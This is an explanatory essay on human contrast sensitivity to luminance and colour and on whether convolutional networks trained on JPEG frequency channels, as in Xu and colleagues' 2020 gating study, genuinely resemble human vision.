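# Do convolutional networks share human sensitivity to colour, luminance and detail, and how can the claim be tested?

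## What human contrast sensitivity is, and what it means for a network to resemble it

Contrast sensitivity measures how faint a pattern can become before a person stops seeing it. It depends on how fine the pattern is and whether it varies in brightness or colour. People detect fine patterns in brightness better than fine patterns in colour, so image formats such as JPEG store colour more coarsely than brightness. Since 2020 several research groups have reported a similar preference in convolutional networks, which are image-processing programs trained on large collections of photographs. The similarity could mean that human vision and the trained networks arrived at the same solution to the same problem. It could also come from the photographs, which cameras and file formats have already fitted to human eyes, or from how the experimenters ran the test. Judging between these explanations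 requires knowing how researchers measure human sensitivity curves, what units they use, and what in the eye and brain gives the curves their shape.

### Measuring a threshold

The usual test pattern is a grating, a set of stripes whose luminance rises and falls as a sine wave. Its spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles in one degree of visual angle, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. Its contrast, as the physicist Michelson defined it, is the difference between the highest and lowest luminance divided by their sum. A grating whose luminance ranges from 99.5 to 100.5 candelas per square metre has a contrast of 0.005. If that is the faintest grating a person can detect, 0.005 is their threshold, and their sensitivity is one divided by the threshold, or 200. A person who needs a contrast of 0.02 has a sensitivity of 50. The contrast sensitivity function, or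 CSF, plots sensitivity against spatial frequency.

Sine waves are a sensible choice because any pattern is a sum of them. Campbell and Robson (1968), in *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*, tested whether a grating's sine-wave components predict when people can see it. A square-wave grating of contrast c contains a sine wave of the same frequency with contrast 4c/π, about 1.27c, plus weaker components of higher frequency. If detection depends only on the main component, a plain sine wave should need about 1.27 times as much contrast as a square wave to be seen. They compared sine, square, rectangular and saw-tooth gratings and found that the main component alone determined the contrast threshold over a wide range of frequencies.

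Asking people whether they see a pattern measures their caution as well as their sensitivity, so experimenters prefer a forced choice. In *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels* (Wuerger, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020), a small patch of grating appeared in one of four quadrants of a display and the observer had to name the quadrant. Guessing gives 25% correct. A computer program adjusted the contrast over 25 to 35 trials to find the threshold, the contrast at which the observer was right 81% of the time. The 81% is a convention. A stricter criterion would lower every measured sensitivity, and a task with two alternatives would have a guessing rate of 50%, so the heights of two sensitivity curves can be compared only if both were measured with the same task and criterion.

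### The human curves

For luminance patterns, the human CSF is band-pass, meaning that sensitivity is highest at middle frequencies and falls off on both sides. Textbooks usually place the peak near 2 to 4 cycles per degree, but it varies with the test conditions. *A Normative Data Set for the Clinical Assessment of Achromatic and Chromatic Contrast Sensitivity* (Kim, Reynaud and colleagues, 2017) reports an average peak at 1.63 cycles per degree in 51 people tested with one eye covered. In Wuerger and colleagues' data, the fitted peak rose from 0.68 cycles per degree in near-darkness to 1.62 on a bright screen of 200 candelas per square metre. Their patches shrank as the stripes became finer, which probably shifted the peak towards lower frequencies because people detect larger patches more easily.

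The curve for colour is low-pass. Researchers measure it with isoluminant gratings, which alternate between two colours at constant luminance, along the red-green and blue-yellow (also called yellow-violet) directions. Kim and colleagues found the highest sensitivities at 0.58 cycles per degree for red-green and 0.49 for blue-yellow, close to the coarsest pattern they used. Wuerger and colleagues tested gratings as coarse as 0.125 cycles per degree, with stripes several degrees wide, and found no systematic drop in sensitivity.

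As patterns become finer, people also stop seeing colour differences before they stop seeing luminance differences. Kathy Mullen published the classic measurements in 1985. Moulden, Kingdom and Wink (1993), citing Mullen together with four earlier studies, put the limit at around 12 cycles per degree for colour and 30 to 40 for luminance. Later figures vary a good deal, and the reasons matter when a network is compared with "the human curve". Kim and colleagues showed no colour pattern finer than 2.39 cycles per degree, so their colour limits come from extending a fitted curve well beyond the data. Williams, Sekiguchi and Brainard (1993), in *Color, contrast sensitivity, and the cone mosaic*, used lasers to avoid the blur of the eye's lens. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, moved a display towards and away from 18 observers to find the distance at which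 a high-contrast pattern vanished. They reported limits of 94 pixels per degree for black-white patterns, 89 for red-green and 53 for yellow-violet. One cycle needs two pixels, so the table gives half of those values.

| Finest visible pattern, in cycles per degree | Luminance | Red-green | Blue-yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, extrapolated | 27.4 | 14.8 | 6.3 |
| Williams and colleagues, lens blur bypassed | 50–60 | 20–27 | about 10 |
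| Ashraf and colleagues (2025), ordinary display | 47 | 44.5 | 26.5 |

The last row, where red-green almost catches up with luminance, probably does not refute the other two. The balance of red and green that has equal luminance differs from person to person, but Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk used one balance for everybody because they wanted figures for display design. A slight mismatch leaves faint luminance stripes in the "colour" pattern, which an observer can detect at frequencies well above those where the colours blend. Wuerger and colleagues had the same problem. Above 4 cycles per degree, their observers were more sensitive to colour than a purely chromatic curve allowed, and adding a small luminance contribution to the model corrected the fit. *Chromatic spatial contrast sensitivity estimated by visual evoked cortical potential and psychophysics* gives the same explanation for colour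 sensitivities that were higher than Mullen's from 4 cycles per degree upwards.

### How the choice of units reverses the ranking

For fine detail, people are less sensitive to colour than to luminance. This is often stated as a general rule, but as a general rule it is wrong, or at least depends on a choice of units that writers rarely mention.

Michelson contrast works for luminance because luminance is a single quantity. A red-green grating with constant luminance has a Michelson luminance contrast of zero, so colour researchers need another measure. One option, which Mullen took, is to treat the pattern as a red grating and a green grating laid over each other, bright red stripes on dark green ones, and to report the contrast of these two components. The other option is cone contrast, which starts from the eye. The retina has three types of cone cell, L, M and S, most sensitive to long,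 middle and short wavelengths. For each type one takes the change in response that the pattern causes, ΔL for example, and divides it by the response to the plain background, L₀. Wuerger and colleagues then combine the three ratios into one number:

C = √( ⅓ [ (ΔL/L₀)² + (ΔM/M₀)² + (ΔS/S₀)² ] )

For a black-white grating, the three ratios are equal and C equals Michelson contrast. Kim and colleagues leave out the factor ⅓, which makes their contrasts √3 times larger and their sensitivities √3 times smaller. Their peak luminance sensitivity of 34.7 would be about 60 on Wuerger and colleagues' scale.

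The two options give different results for colour because the sensitivities of the L and M cones overlap heavily. Each type responds to both the red and the green light, so when red increases and green decreases, the two changes largely cancel inside each cone. As a simplified example, suppose the red light produces 60% of the L cones' response to the background and the green light 40%, while for the M cones the shares are 30% and 70%. A red-green grating with a component contrast of 0.02 then changes the L response by (0.6 − 0.4) × 0.02 = 0.004 and the M response by (0.3 − 0.7) × 0.02 = −0.008. With no change in the S cones, C is about 0.0052.

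Suppose that an observer's red-green threshold is 0.02 and that the same observer detects a luminance grating at 0.01. In component contrast, the observer's sensitivity is 50 for colour and 100 for luminance, so it is twice as high for luminance. In cone contrast, luminance sensitivity is still 100, but colour sensitivity is 1/0.0052, or about 194. Sensitivity is now almost twice as high for colour, although the observer, the patterns and the responses are the same.

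Real measurements in cone contrast support this, often by a larger margin. In *Colour is What the Eye Sees Best*, Chaparro, Stromeyer and colleagues (1993) found that people detected the most visible small coloured spot 5 to 9 times better than the most visible small luminance spot. Kim and colleagues' average peak sensitivities were 204.6 for red-green, 34.7 for luminance and 28.5 for blue-yellow. Wuerger and colleagues' fitted peaks at 200 candelas per square metre were 508.9 for red-green, 50.9 for luminance and 64.4 for blue-yellow, so the two studies differ on whether luminance or blue-yellow has the lowest peak. Wuerger and colleagues attribute part of the red-green advantage to the definition of contrast.

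The advantage belongs to coarse patterns only. Kim and colleagues describe each curve by a parabola on logarithmic axes, which one can write in terms of the peak sensitivity S_max, the peak frequency f_max and the cut-off frequency f_c at which sensitivity has fallen to 1:

log S(f) = log S_max × [ 1 − ( log(f/f_max) / log(f_c/f_max) )² ]

With their average values, the formula gives sensitivities of about 176 for red-green and 31 for luminance at 1 cycle per degree, and about 3 for red-green and 8 for luminance at 10 cycles per degree. The curves cross near 5 cycles per degree, but this figure needs caution because the colour curve is extrapolated in that range. A more defensible version of the common statement is that people resolve finer detail in luminance than in colour, but in broad patterns they need a much smaller difference in cone signals to notice a red-green change than a luminance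 change.

Component contrast describes the light a display emits, and cone contrast describes what reaches the nervous system after the cones have absorbed that light. Neither is the one correct unit. A network has no cones and receives red, green and blue pixel values. If an experimenter reports a network's sensitivity in pixel units and compares it with a human curve in cone contrast, the conversion between units can by itself create or remove a resemblance.

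### What gives the human curves their shape

The eye's optics, the mosaic of cones, lateral inhibition in the retina, and later stages of the nervous system all contribute to human contrast sensitivity. The lens and pupil blur the image, which reduces the contrast of fine patterns. Williams and colleagues found that less than a tenth of the contrast remains at about 60 cycles per degree. At around the same frequency, the cones become too widely spaced to represent the stripes, so the optics remove most of the detail that the cones would otherwise misrepresent. The blur is worse at short wavelengths, because the eye cannot focus all wavelengths at once and normally focuses the long ones. The S cones, which detect short wavelengths and make up about 5% of all cones, therefore receive a badly blurred image.

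The simplest explanation of human contrast sensitivity would rest on optics and cones alone, and Banks, Geisler and Bennett argued in 1987 that these do explain luminance sensitivity at high frequencies. Williams and colleagues tested the idea by bypassing the eye's optics. When two laser beams enter the eye, they interfere and form stripes directly on the retina, so the lens cannot blur them. The team superimposed red and green stripes and let them drift slowly in opposite directions. The observer saw a yellow luminance grating when the two sets coincided, and a red-green grating when each set fell in the other's gaps. Sekiguchi (1993), who describes the method more fully, explains that the drift was a way around head movements, which would otherwise misalign the two colours.

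Williams and colleagues then simulated an ideal observer, a decision rule that makes the best possible use of every photon the cones catch. They divided human sensitivity by ideal sensitivity to get a measure of efficiency. Any variation in this ratio across spatial frequencies had to come from the nervous system. Changing the pattern's colour moved the ideal observer's whole sensitivity curve up or down without changing its shape. The three human observers' efficiency, however, dropped at both low and high frequencies, and at the high end it dropped faster for red-green than for luminance. Stretching the red-green data along the frequency axis by a factor of 1.8 brought them into line with the luminance data, so the neural machinery for red-green carries a little over half the range of detail that the machinery for luminance does.

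After correction for the scarcity of S cones, blue-yellow sensitivity matched red-green sensitivity in the two observers for whom both were measured. Much of the weakness of blue-yellow sensitivity in ordinary viewing is therefore due to optics and cone numbers. Red-green efficiency also declined somewhat at low frequencies, so the red-green pathway may have weak lateral inhibition, although many accounts describe it as purely low-pass.

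Lateral inhibition is the main reason the luminance curve falls at low frequencies. A retinal ganglion cell, which sends the eye's output to the brain, adds signals from a small central group of cones and subtracts signals from a wider surround. The two nearly cancel under a broad, even patch of light. In *An image-computable spatio-chromatic receptive field model of the midget retinal ganglion cell*, Cottaris, Wandell and Brainard (2026) computed the CSF of a simulated retina twice, once from the cone responses and once from the responses of midget ganglion cells, by far the most numerous type in central vision. The luminance and red-green curves were both low-pass at the cones. At the ganglion cells, only the luminance curve had a mild dip at low frequencies. In the fovea, the centre of gaze, each midget cell has a single L or M cone at its centre and a mixture of both in its surround.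 A red-green pattern drives L and M cones in opposite directions, so their contributions to the surround mostly cancel and the centre's signal remains.

At high frequencies, the same simulated retina was about equally sensitive to red-green and to luminance, whereas people lose sensitivity to red-green first, with or without lens blur. Cottaris and colleagues conclude that the linear receptive fields of these cells do not cause the loss. Their model leaves out the cells' nonlinear behaviour and timing, so it does not show where the loss occurs, but the brain is an obvious candidate. There is independent evidence that later stages shape the CSF. According to NYU's *Perception Lecture Notes*, after a person has stared at a grating of 8 cycles per degree for some time, sensitivity falls for gratings near that frequency and hardly at all elsewhere. A single filter would lose sensitivity at all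 frequencies, so the CSF looks more like the outline of many overlapping neural filters, each with its own preferred frequency.

Optics may help explain differences between individuals. Oh, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in human optics explain idiosyncratic patterns in the red-green spatial contrast*, measured red-green sensitivity in 32 people at five frequencies from 3 to 18 cycles per degree. The group average fell smoothly, but many individual curves had a notch in the middle. The team then used optical measurements from other people to simulate what cones would receive through 79 different eyes, and trained a simple linear classifier to identify the patterns from the cone responses. For each participant, they chose the best-fitting simulated eye and one overall scale factor. This accounted for 83% of the variance, compared with 69% for a rescaled group average and 89% for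 a model limited only by measurement noise. Choosing the best of 79 curves allows a lot of flexibility in fitting five points, and the study did not measure the participants' own optics. Still, the result is broadly consistent with the earlier work, in that the nervous system seems to set the general difference between colour and luminance, while each person's optics add individual variations. An average human curve may therefore have a shape that no individual has, because averaging can smooth out features that many people share.

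### What a convolutional network does with an image

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, for red, green and blue. A convolutional network passes this grid through a series of layers. In each layer a filter, which is a small block of numbers called weights, slides across the image. At every position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. A filter three pixels wide and three high needs 27 weights for a colour image. The sums form a new map, called a channel. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 channels, which become the input to the next layer. Between layers the network applies a simple nonlinear step, such as setting negative values to zero. The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them over millions of images to reduce errors on a task such as naming the object in a photograph. A learned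 feature is the pattern that a filter, or a chain of filters, responds to after training, such as an edge at a certain angle in the early layers or perhaps a dog's ear in the late ones.

Many networks take red, green and blue values as input, but image files usually store a transformed version of them. JPEG converts the three values into luma (Y) and two chroma signals (Cb and Cr), then separates each into coarse and fine components. Luma is the weighted sum 0.299 red + 0.587 green + 0.114 blue. Cb is proportional to blue minus luma and Cr to red minus luma, so both differences are zero for any shade of grey. Luma and chroma are similar, but not identical, to the luminance and colour directions used in vision research. Luma is computed from pixel values that are not proportional to physical light, and a pattern that varies only in Cr will usually vary slightly in luminance too. The Cb and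 Cr axes also differ from the directions that isolate the cone-opponent signals. A finding about chroma in a network therefore applies only approximately to colour as vision scientists measure it.

Frequency also has to be converted. A network has no viewing distance, so its natural unit is cycles per image. An image 224 pixels wide, a common size, can hold at most 112 cycles. A grating with 8 cycles across the image corresponds to 2 cycles per degree if we assume the image fills 4 degrees of the visual field, and to 0.5 if we assume it fills 16. An experimenter who chooses the assumed size after seeing the results can make the network's peak match the human one.

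Human contrast sensitivity depends on viewing conditions, so there is no single human CSF. The most complete summary is *castleCSF*, a formula that Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024) fitted to 18 datasets at once. It takes the spatial frequency, flicker rate, colour direction, background colour and luminance, patch area and distance from the centre of gaze, and returns an average observer's sensitivity in cone contrast. Its typical error is 3.59 decibels, a factor of about 1.5, comparable to the differences between observers in many of the datasets. It describes people viewing ordinary displays and leaves out studies that adjusted the colours for each observer, so it is a better reference for practical viewing than for isolated colour pathways. Comparing a network with it still requires choosing a luminance and patch size, and different choices give different human curves.

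### Three claims of rising strength

Statements that a network "sees like a human" tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the curves match. It holds if the network's sensitivities, in common units and with the assumed viewing size fixed beforehand, have about the same peak, slopes and ordering of luminance and colour as the human ones. A high correlation is not enough. Correlation ignores overall height, so a network ten times less sensitive than people at every frequency would still correlate perfectly, and any two curves that decline smoothly will correlate to some extent. Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues criticise published curves from deep networks for correlating with human data without predicting human sensitivity accurately. A match in one condition also doesn't establish a match in others. Wuerger and colleagues found that the human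 luminance curve loses its band-pass shape in very dim light, but a network that receives rescaled pixel values cannot reproduce this change because its input doesn't include the absolute light level.

A stronger claim, common adaptation, is that the curves match because human vision and the network both adjusted to the same image statistics or the same task. The idea is plausible for human vision. Chaparro and colleagues suggest that high sensitivity to colour may compensate for the low colour contrasts in natural scenes. In networks, researchers can test the idea directly. An untrained network of the same design should lack the human-like curve, and training on photographs with altered colours, or on a different task, should shift the curve in the direction the explanation predicts. Without such controls, a matching curve gives little support to common adaptation, because the network's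 design could have produced the curve before any learning.

The strongest claim is a shared mechanism, meaning that the same operations produce the curves. Two systems can adapt to the same world through different operations. The low-frequency dip in the luminance curve, for example, could arise in more than one way. The retina subtracts the signal from a surround from the signal at the centre. A network could learn the same operation, using a filter whose weights sum to zero, with positive weights in the middle and negative ones around them. It could also pass slow gradients through every layer and lose them only at the end, because they do not help to name objects. Either way, the measured curve would show the same dip. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to find the filters responsible, change them, and check that the curve changes as predicted, much as Cottaris and colleagues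 compared sensitivity before and after the ganglion cells.

If a network shares the human mechanism, it should also reproduce effects that were not used to find the match. For example, after people stare at a grating of 8 cycles per degree, they become less sensitive to gratings near that frequency. An ordinary network with fixed weights responds the same way to an image no matter how many times it receives it, so it lacks at least that part of the human mechanism. The difference is even clearer on the falling right-hand side of the curve, because a good part of that fall in people comes from the eye's lens, which a network does not have.

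### Other ways to get a match

Most training photographs have passed through technology that engineers designed around human vision. Many cameras place a coloured filter over each pixel of the sensor, so they sample each colour more coarsely than the image as a whole. JPEG files commonly store chroma at half the resolution in each direction. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk question reducing chroma resolution for red-green patterns, but almost every lossy image and video format does it. A network that makes little use of fine colour may therefore resemble human vision because this technology left little fine colour in its training images.

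Preprocessing can add to this effect or remove it. Researchers normally shrink photographs before training. Shrinking them by more than a factor of two discards the spatial frequencies at which JPEG compression had removed colour information, so a network can learn different things from the same JPEG collection at different image sizes. Rescaling the red, green and blue values, which is also routine, changes the size of colour differences relative to brightness differences before the image reaches the network's first filter.

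The readout is the rule that turns a network's internal numbers into a decision, like a person's button press. It may be a classifier that the experimenter trains to tell a grating from a blank field, or a distance between two sets of responses. The readout itself may produce part of the resulting sensitivity curve. In a simulation by Oh and colleagues, a linear classifier applied to blurred cone responses, with no trained visual layers, reproduced the red-green curves of individual people. A human-like curve from a deep network is therefore stronger evidence that the network shares human sensitivity if the same readout applied to raw pixels fails to produce one.

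Colour gratings that are isoluminant for a standard observer may not be isoluminant for a particular person or for a network, which has its own weighting of red, green and blue. The network may then respond to the remaining difference in brightness, and the experimenter may wrongly attribute that response to colour. Vision scientists can ask each observer to adjust a flickering pattern until the flicker is weakest, as Kim and colleagues did, and use that setting as the person's point of equal luminance. A network needs an equivalent calibration, which the weights of the luma formula do not provide.

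## A network that chooses among JPEG frequency channels

An early claim that convolutional networks resemble human vision in their use of colour and detail came from an attempt to save bandwidth. Most image classifiers accept photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, so software first shrinks larger photographs, which loses detail. In *Learning in the Frequency Domain* (2020), Xu, Wang and colleagues kept the photographs larger, split them into frequency components as JPEG does, and trained a network to discard the components it could do without. The components it kept mostly carried coarse patterns and brightness. People are also more sensitive to some frequencies than others, and the team concluded that networks "may indeed exhibit similar characteristics" to human vision.

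### From pixels to 192 channels

JPEG cuts each of its three signals, luma (Y) and the two chroma signals Cb and Cr, into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and applies a discrete cosine transform, or DCT, to every block. The DCT rewrites the 64 pixel values as a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns. Each pattern is a cosine wave running down the block multiplied by another running across it, and its weight is called a coefficient. Park and Johnson (2023), in *RGB no more*, give the coefficient for pattern (u, v) as

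X(u,v) = ¼ α(u) α(v) Σ x(m,n) cos[π(2m+1)u/16] cos[π(2n+1)v/16]

Here x(m,n) is the value of the pixel in row m and column n, the sum runs over all 64 pixels, u and v go from 0 to 7, and α is 1/√2 for index 0 and 1 for the rest. When u and v are both 0, the cosines all equal 1 and the coefficient is eight times the block's average value. If every pixel in a block is 10, that coefficient is therefore 80 and the other 63 are zero. An index of u corresponds to u half-cycles across eight pixels, so index 7 is close to the finest pattern that a row of pixels can hold. The transform itself loses no information, because the 64 coefficients are enough to rebuild the block exactly.

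The losses come from two other steps, and engineers designed both around human eyesight. One is the reduction in chroma resolution. The other comes after the DCT, when the encoder divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result. As Gueguen, Sergeev and colleagues (2018) explain in *Faster Neural Networks Straight from JPEG*, this stores fine patterns less accurately than coarse ones. The JPEG standard includes example tables of step sizes, which common software uses unchanged at a quality setting of 50 and scales down for higher settings. These are the steps for patterns with equal indices in both directions:

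| Index u = v | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luma, quality 50 | 16 | 12 | 16 | 29 | 68 | 104 | 120 | 99 |
| Chroma, quality 50 | 17 | 21 | 56 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Luma, quality 96 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Chroma, quality 96 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

At quality 50, JPEG divides a luma coefficient of 40 at index 3 by 29 and rounds the result to 1, which the decoder restores as 29. In chroma, it divides the same coefficient by 99 and rounds the result to 0, so the pattern disappears. At quality 96, both coefficients are preserved exactly.

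Gueguen and colleagues had already fed DCT coefficients from JPEG files straight into a network, mainly to save decoding time. Xu and colleagues started from decoded photographs, resized and cropped them, and then computed the DCT. For each pattern, they arranged the coefficients from all the blocks into a map, in the order of the blocks. The 64 patterns for each of Y, Cb and Cr give 192 maps, or frequency channels. A photograph of 448 by 448 pixels has 56 by 56 blocks, so each channel is a map of 56 by 56 numbers. ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers, normally produces maps of that size after its first few layers. The team rescaled each channel by its mean and variance in the training set, removed those first layers, and connected the channels to the rest of the network.

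In a 448-pixel image, index u corresponds to about 28u cycles per image (the unit used for networks), from 28 for index 1 to 196 for index 7.

### How the gate opens and closes channels

Xu and colleagues placed a small trainable module, the gate, in front of the network. For each photograph, the gate averages every 56 by 56 map into a single number. A trainable layer mixes the 192 averages into 192 new numbers, one for each channel. The gate multiplies each new number by two trainable weights, and the resulting pair, after scaling, gives the probabilities that the channel will be closed or open. In their example, a pair of 7.5 and 2.5 means that the gate closes the channel 75% of the time. The gate then uses those probabilities to draw a 0 (closed) or a 1 (open), known as a Bernoulli sample, and multiplies the whole map by it, so a closed channel reaches the network as zeros.

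Random draws interfere with training. Training adjusts each weight according to how the error changes when the weight changes slightly, and a draw that jumps from 0 to 1 has no such slope. The Gumbel-softmax trick adds a particular kind of random noise to the logarithms of the two probabilities and picks the option with the larger total, which gives the same odds as the original draw. When computing slopes, training replaces this hard choice with a smooth function, so the gate can learn together with the classifier.

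Nothing so far would discourage the gate from leaving every channel open. The training loss therefore includes a price:

L = L_acc + λ × (number of open channels)

In this formula, L_acc is the usual loss for the task, which is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. The penalty for each open channel is λ, which was 0.1 for the ImageNet heat map. At that setting, opening a channel reduces the total loss only if it lowers L_acc by more than 0.1.

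### What the gate selected

Xu and colleagues trained one network to name the objects in ImageNet photographs and another to outline the objects in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They then plotted heat maps of how often each channel was open across the validation photographs. Low frequencies were open much more often than high ones, and luma channels more often than chroma channels. On ImageNet, at least 80% of the channels had a 3% or lower probability of being open. The COCO map was similar, which the team took to suggest that the preference would extend to other demanding visual tasks. However, the two maps are probably not independent, because the COCO network was a fine-tuned version of the frequency-domain ResNet-50 and may have inherited its preferences.

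One exception to the general trend is that both networks favoured channels 6 and 9 over channels 3 and 5 in Cb and Cr, although higher numbers mean higher frequencies. If the numbers follow JPEG's usual zig-zag order, channels 3 and 5 hold two half-cycles in a single direction, vertical or horizontal, and channels 6 and 9 hold three. Human sensitivity to colour falls steadily as patterns get finer, so a network that shared it should have preferred channels 3 and 5.

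The comparison with people was also quite loose. Xu and colleagues cited a paper on image quality for the unequal sensitivity of human vision, but they plotted no human curve and measured no thresholds. Their result therefore doesn't support even the weakest claim of resemblance, which is that two curves match in common units. The heat maps also could not have revealed the band-pass shape of human luminance sensitivity. The channel with both indices at 0 is in effect a thumbnail of 56 by 56 pixels, which holds every pattern coarser than about 28 cycles per image. If the photograph fills 10 degrees of the visual field, this one channel covers everything up to 2.8 cycles per degree, including the peak of human sensitivity in many measurements and the whole decline in sensitivity at lower frequencies.

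The comparison for colour again depends on the units. At low spatial frequencies, humans are more sensitive to red-green than to luminance when sensitivity is measured in cone contrast, so a network that preferred luma at all frequencies would differ from humans there.

### Usefulness at a price is not sensitivity

Training rewards an open channel only if it improves the network's answers enough to outweigh the penalty for opening it. The gate's choices therefore reflect how useful each channel is, which can differ greatly from how sensitive the network is to it. A contrast threshold measures sensitivity by finding the faintest pattern the network can detect.

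Suppose that channels A and B carry exactly the same map. With both closed, L_acc is 1.0. Opening either one lowers it to 0.5, and opening the other as well doesn't lower it further. With a penalty of 0.1 per open channel, the total loss is 1.0 with both closed, 0.6 with one open and 0.7 with both open. Training will therefore close one of them, and which one depends on the random starting weights. That channel also tends to stay closed, because it delivers only zeros and so training doesn't update the classifier's weights for it. The heat map would show A near 100% and B near 0%, or the reverse, although the two are equally informative. A network trained without the penalty could respond equally strongly to both.

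Real frequency channels overlap a good deal, though they are not duplicates. The outline of a red apple among leaves produces fine detail in both luma and chroma at the same places. Once the luma channels supply the outline, the chroma channels add little, and may not improve the result enough to offset the penalty for opening them. The preference for luma could therefore mean that fine colour is redundant for naming objects, even if the network could use it well. Overlap might also explain the odd result for channels 3 and 5, if neighbouring open channels already supply most of what they contain, but nobody seems to have tested this.

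The exact channels the gate selects seem to have little effect on accuracy. Xu and colleagues trained new networks on 24 fixed channels, chosen in three ways, and measured top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the network's first answer is right.

| Input to ResNet-50 | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Red, green and blue pixels, 224 × 224 | 75.78% |
| All 192 frequency channels | 77.19% |
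| 24 channels picked by the gate | 77.17% |
| 24 channels, roughly a square of low frequencies | 77.20% |
| 24 channels, roughly a triangle of low frequencies | 77.15% |

The square and the triangle differ by 24 photographs in a validation set of 50,000, or about 0.05 percentage points. Each score has a standard error of about 0.19 points from chance alone, so the experiment cannot rank the three patterns. The gate selected 14 luma, 5 Cb and 5 Cr channels, and the other two patterns probably had similar shares. The comparison shows that a few coarse channels are sufficient. Showing that they are necessary would have required testing 24 high-frequency channels, or 8 each from Y, Cb and Cr, and the paper reports neither test. The DCT networks' advantage over networks given ordinary pixels is not evidence about frequency preferences either, because the DCT networks started with photographs that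 had four times as many pixels.

The gate's input is a further weakness, because positive and negative DCT coefficients cancel when averaged. A coefficient's sign depends on whether the light or the dark part of a pattern comes first, so two blocks with coefficients of +40 and −40 average to zero, the same as two blocks with no detail. Across a whole photograph this cancellation is nearly complete. Park and Johnson describe the coefficients as virtually zero-centred, and Wen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Noises Bother Human and Neural Networks In the Same Way?*, measure the energy at each frequency by the coefficients' spread, not their average. The exceptions are the three channels with both indices at 0, whose averages give the photograph's overall brightness and colour.

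The gate therefore receives very little information about how much fine detail a photograph contains. It can learn a fixed ranking of channels for the whole collection, and perhaps adjust it for a mostly green picture, but it can hardly learn to open the fine-detail channels for a photograph full of fur or print. The heat maps are probably close to a single ranking by average usefulness, although the team describes the selection as dynamic, meaning that it varies from image to image. Averaging the absolute values of the coefficients would have avoided the problem.

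### How much of the pattern was already in the photographs

Compression is less likely than one might expect to have already removed the fine colour from ImageNet. Ehrlich (2021), in *Compression in the ImageNet Dataset*, read the compression settings from the files. The vast majority store chroma at full resolution (4:4:4). Only around 10% use 4:2:0, which halves chroma resolution in both directions and is the default in many JPEG programs. Most files have a quality setting of 96, where the steps in the table above are small compared with a coefficient range of roughly −1,000 to 1,000.

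These settings describe only the most recent save of each file. The originals may have been compressed more heavily, but shrinking a photograph removes much of the damage. Li, De Sa and Sampson (2020) used this in *Optimizing JPEG Quantization for Classification Networks* to obtain uncompressed test images. They downloaded the large originals behind ImageNetV2, a newer test set, and shrank them from an average of 1,933 by 1,592 pixels to the size of ordinary ImageNet images, on average 482 by 415. Even with chroma stored at half resolution, an original of average size would have about 966 colour samples across, twice as many as the smaller image can hold. The originals of the older ImageNet photographs may have been smaller, so some fine colour may still have been lost. This loss could add to the preference for luma but is unlikely to be the main cause. Ehrlich's survey does not cover COCO,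 where more of the files may use the common default.

Enlargement is a separate problem. A photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, a common size in ImageNet, has to grow by a factor of about 1.2 before it can fill a square of 448 pixels. Enlarging adds pixels but no detail. Park and Johnson describe a way of doubling an image's size directly in its DCT coefficients. It keeps the coefficients of each 4 by 4 block and fills the rest of an 8 by 8 block with zeros, so 48 of the 64 positions start out empty. Ordinary resizing gives a similar result, though not exactly zero. The effect on the network depends heavily on the enlargement factor:

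| Typical case | Enlargement | Indices left nearly empty |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photograph, 375 pixels high, ResNet-50 input of 448 | 1.2 times | 7 |
| The same photograph, MobileNetV2 input of 896 | 2.4 times | 4 to 7 |
| Tiny ImageNet picture, 64 pixels high, input of 448 | 7 times | 2 to 7 |

These figures are rough estimates based on comparing the finest pattern the original can hold with the frequency of each index. In the first case, enlargement empties only the highest channels, although the common practice of training on random crops would enlarge parts of photographs further. The gate closed channels far below index 7, so enlargement explains some, but not most, of the ImageNet heat map. It matters more for the team's results with MobileNetV2, a smaller network, which reached 72.4% with 24 channels and 72.3% with 32. In a typical photograph at that size, about three quarters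 of the 192 channels would have held almost nothing anyway.

The remaining explanation is the make-up of photographs before any processing. Coarse patterns carry much more energy than fine ones, and brightness varies more than colour. Xu and colleagues rescaled every channel to the same variance, so smaller values alone do not explain why the network closed the fine channels. But rescaling a weak channel also magnifies its noise. If a fine chroma channel contains mostly rounding error and residue from resizing, closing it makes sense for any system that has to name objects, whether or not that system resembles human vision.

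### Later work with frequency channels

The closest thing to a replication is *Explicitly Increasing Input Information Density for Vision Transformers on Small Datasets*, by Chen, Qin and colleagues (2022). They trained a ResNet-50 on all 192 channels, without a gate or a penalty for using channels. They then scored each channel by setting the others to zero and applying GradCAM, which estimates how much each part of an input contributes to a network's output. The scores agreed closely with the gate's choices, and they called the close agreement surprising. On Tiny ImageNet, a vision transformer (a network that relates distant parts of an image to each other directly) reached 57.36% with the 18 best channels, 57.02% with a square of 24 channels following Xu and colleagues, and 53.11% with all 192.

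The agreement does answer one objection, because a channel that scores low when there is no penalty for using channels has not simply been dropped in favour of a duplicate. The study is weaker than the original on the other objections. Enlarging 64-pixel pictures to 448 pixels leaves only 4 of the 64 luma channels with much content, so a preference for low frequencies was almost unavoidable. Removing the nearly empty channels probably also explains why accuracy rose. Chen and colleagues halved the resolution of the chroma channels, Cb and Cr, before the DCT, and gave people's lower sensitivity to colour as the reason. This removed the finest colour detail before they measured how much the network relied on it. They also plotted the energy of all 192 channels and found that most of the selected ones were among the few with high energy.

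Other projects build the human-inspired priorities into the network from the start. Some of the most successful designs by Gueguen and colleagues pass luma through more layers than chroma. *Discrete Cosin TransFormer* (2023) compresses its frequency input using a JPEG-inspired method and reports no loss of performance. These results show that a network can do well with these priorities, but they provide little evidence about whether other priorities would work as well or better.

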